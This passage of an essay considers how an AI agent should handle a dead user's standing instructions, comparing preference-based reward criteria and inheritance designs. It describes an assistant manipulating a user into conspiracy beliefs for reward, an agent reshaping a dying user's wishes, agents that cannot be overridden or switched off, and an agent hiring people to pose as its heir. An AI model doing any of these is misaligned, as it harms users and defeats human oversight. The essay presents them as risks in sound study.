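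To say what the assistant should aim at, we have to choose which preferences do the scoring. Three of the criteria that Carroll and colleagues compare are:

- Real-time reward: add up R_θt, so the person's preferences at each step judge that step.
- Initial reward: add up R_θ0, so the preferences at the start judge everything.
- Final reward: add up R_θH, so the preferences at the end judge everything.

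Their examples concern living people, but the criteria can also be tested on someone who dies. Suppose that Nora and another donor, Omar, each tell an agent to make twelve monthly gifts, and that each gift scores 1 under their preferences at the time. After six months, Nora dies. Omar, unprompted by his agent, reads more about the charity and decides that it wastes money. Every gift, including those already made, scores −1 under his new preferences. Suppose also that the agents can foresee all this, and that gifts score 0 when there are no preferences to score them by.

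| Criterion | Gifts for Omar, who changes his mind | Gifts for Nora, who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 6 | 6, then indifferent |
| Final reward | 0 | Indifferent about all 12 |
| Initial reward | 12 | 12 |
| Natural shifts: the preferences the person would have had without the AI | 6 | 6, then indifferent |
| Constrained: real-time reward, but the AI may not influence preferences | 6 | 6, then indifferent |
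| Myopic: each step considered alone | 6 | 6, then indifferent |
| Privileged: one set of preferences the designer picks | 12 or 0 | 12, if the designer picks her preferences while alive |
| ParetoUD: do nothing that any of the person's preferences would rate below inaction | 0 | 12 |

It seems natural to want six gifts from Omar and, if people's wishes can outlast them, twelve from Nora. None of the eight criteria gives both answers. Initial reward follows Nora's wish but doesn't account for Omar's change of mind. ParetoUD distinguishes the two donors, but it is so restrictive that it cancels even the six gifts Omar made gladly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that every criterion they examined either risks influencing people in undesirable ways or restricts the agent too much.

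We could get the desired result with a simple amendment: use real-time reward while the person is alive, and evaluate everything after their death by their last preferences. Omar's later opinion then replaces his earlier one, while Nora's stays in force because she never abandoned it, much as Luper and Asker's principle implies. The amendment also doesn't revive the gym membership, because Nora's preferences while she was alive gave no value to a membership she couldn't use.

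But the amendment makes the user's last preferences extremely important, and the agent may be able to influence them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first time scores −100 because he doesn't want to see them, but it turns him into a believer, and each later time scores 100. Over three or more steps, converting him earns more real-time reward than leaving him alone. Under the amendment, an agent that persuaded a dying user to adopt easily satisfied wishes could go on scoring well forever, and the user could never change back.

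Later work also has trouble deciding which changes should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences shifted between sessions of a study, and that some groups came to rely on fewer of the facts in front of them. A designer might prefer their earlier answers if they had stopped paying attention, but the later answers would be better if they had worked out what mattered to them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't distinguish an AI that only satisfies expressed preferences from one that succeeds by shaping what people want. The same difficulties arise for Nora, whose agent would need to know whether her last instruction was a considered change or a slip.

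### Acting on the wish or leaving it to the living

The diaries are the strongest case for letting the agent act, because the people who would otherwise decide may be the ones Nora didn't want reading them. An executor who reads them to decide whether to delete them has already frustrated her wish. Hu and Long point to Franz Kafka, who trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, which is why we can read *The Trial*. An agent that no relative or court could override would have carried out the instruction. WAKE similarly says that "The dead cannot be overruled" when users and their heirs conflict.

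People who leave money also worry that nobody will know what they would have wanted in circumstances they didn't foresee. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, gives the example of Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help needy people in one Californian county. The fund grew so much that its trustees wanted to help other counties too, and the courts had to work out her intentions. Murphy, a lawyer, imagines training an AI on someone's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, so that trustees could consult it. Because software can't legally be a trustee in most American states, he suggests using a company as trustee, with rules that require its human manager to follow the AI's directions.

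However, the AI's answer would only be a prediction of what Mrs Buck would have said. It would have the same defect as Christopher Pelkey's courtroom video, which presented someone else's guess in his own voice. Trustees could reasonably treat the answer as evidence of what she wanted, but it is much harder to justify obeying it as if she had decided.

The main argument for involving living people is that instructions have gaps, which a dead user can no longer fill. If Nora's charity merged with a property developer while she was alive, she would notice and cancel her gift, but after her death her agent might keep paying because the account name was the same. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, argue that because a dead user can't monitor and correct an agent, its behaviour can drift undetected. They are especially concerned about agents that run on blockchains, networks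 of independent computers that no single party can switch off. Such an agent stops when its money runs out, but anyone can revive it decades later by sending more.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design (a kind of structured science fiction), imagines a 2035 rule requiring every agent to have a human owner and an heir, and explores ways to cheat it. Criminals could forge proof of someone's death to take over their agents, or hide a real death so that the agents keep working for whoever holds the passwords. An agent could also hire people to pose as its heir. The paper gives no evidence of how often such fraud happens, but the fraud would be a problem whether an agent is meant to carry out a dead user's wish or hand control to an executor, because both require reliable proof of death.

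By default, the agent should stop spending, leave Nora's private files unopened, and give the executor a list of its instructions with whatever she said about them. The executor could then end the gym membership and decide about the charity according to the will. The agent could still deliver letters Nora had finished, if her daughter wanted them, but it shouldn't write new ones. Most standing instructions can be handled this way, but it would be a mistake to leave a decision to the living if Nora made clear that she wanted something done after her death and had good reason not to leave it to them.

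Nora's diaries should be protected in a way that doesn't depend on the executor's restraint. If she had confirmed that she wanted them deleted after her death, the agent could wait a few weeks before deleting them in case the report of her death was false, as in Hu and Long's design, where any authenticated sign of life halts the process. But by then the files might belong to her estate, and the agent would have no clear authority to destroy them. She could avoid this problem by encrypting them while she was alive and giving nobody the key. Morgan Legal Group warns that people who do this with cryptocurrency leave their heirs with nothing, but Nora would want her diaries to be unreadable after her death.
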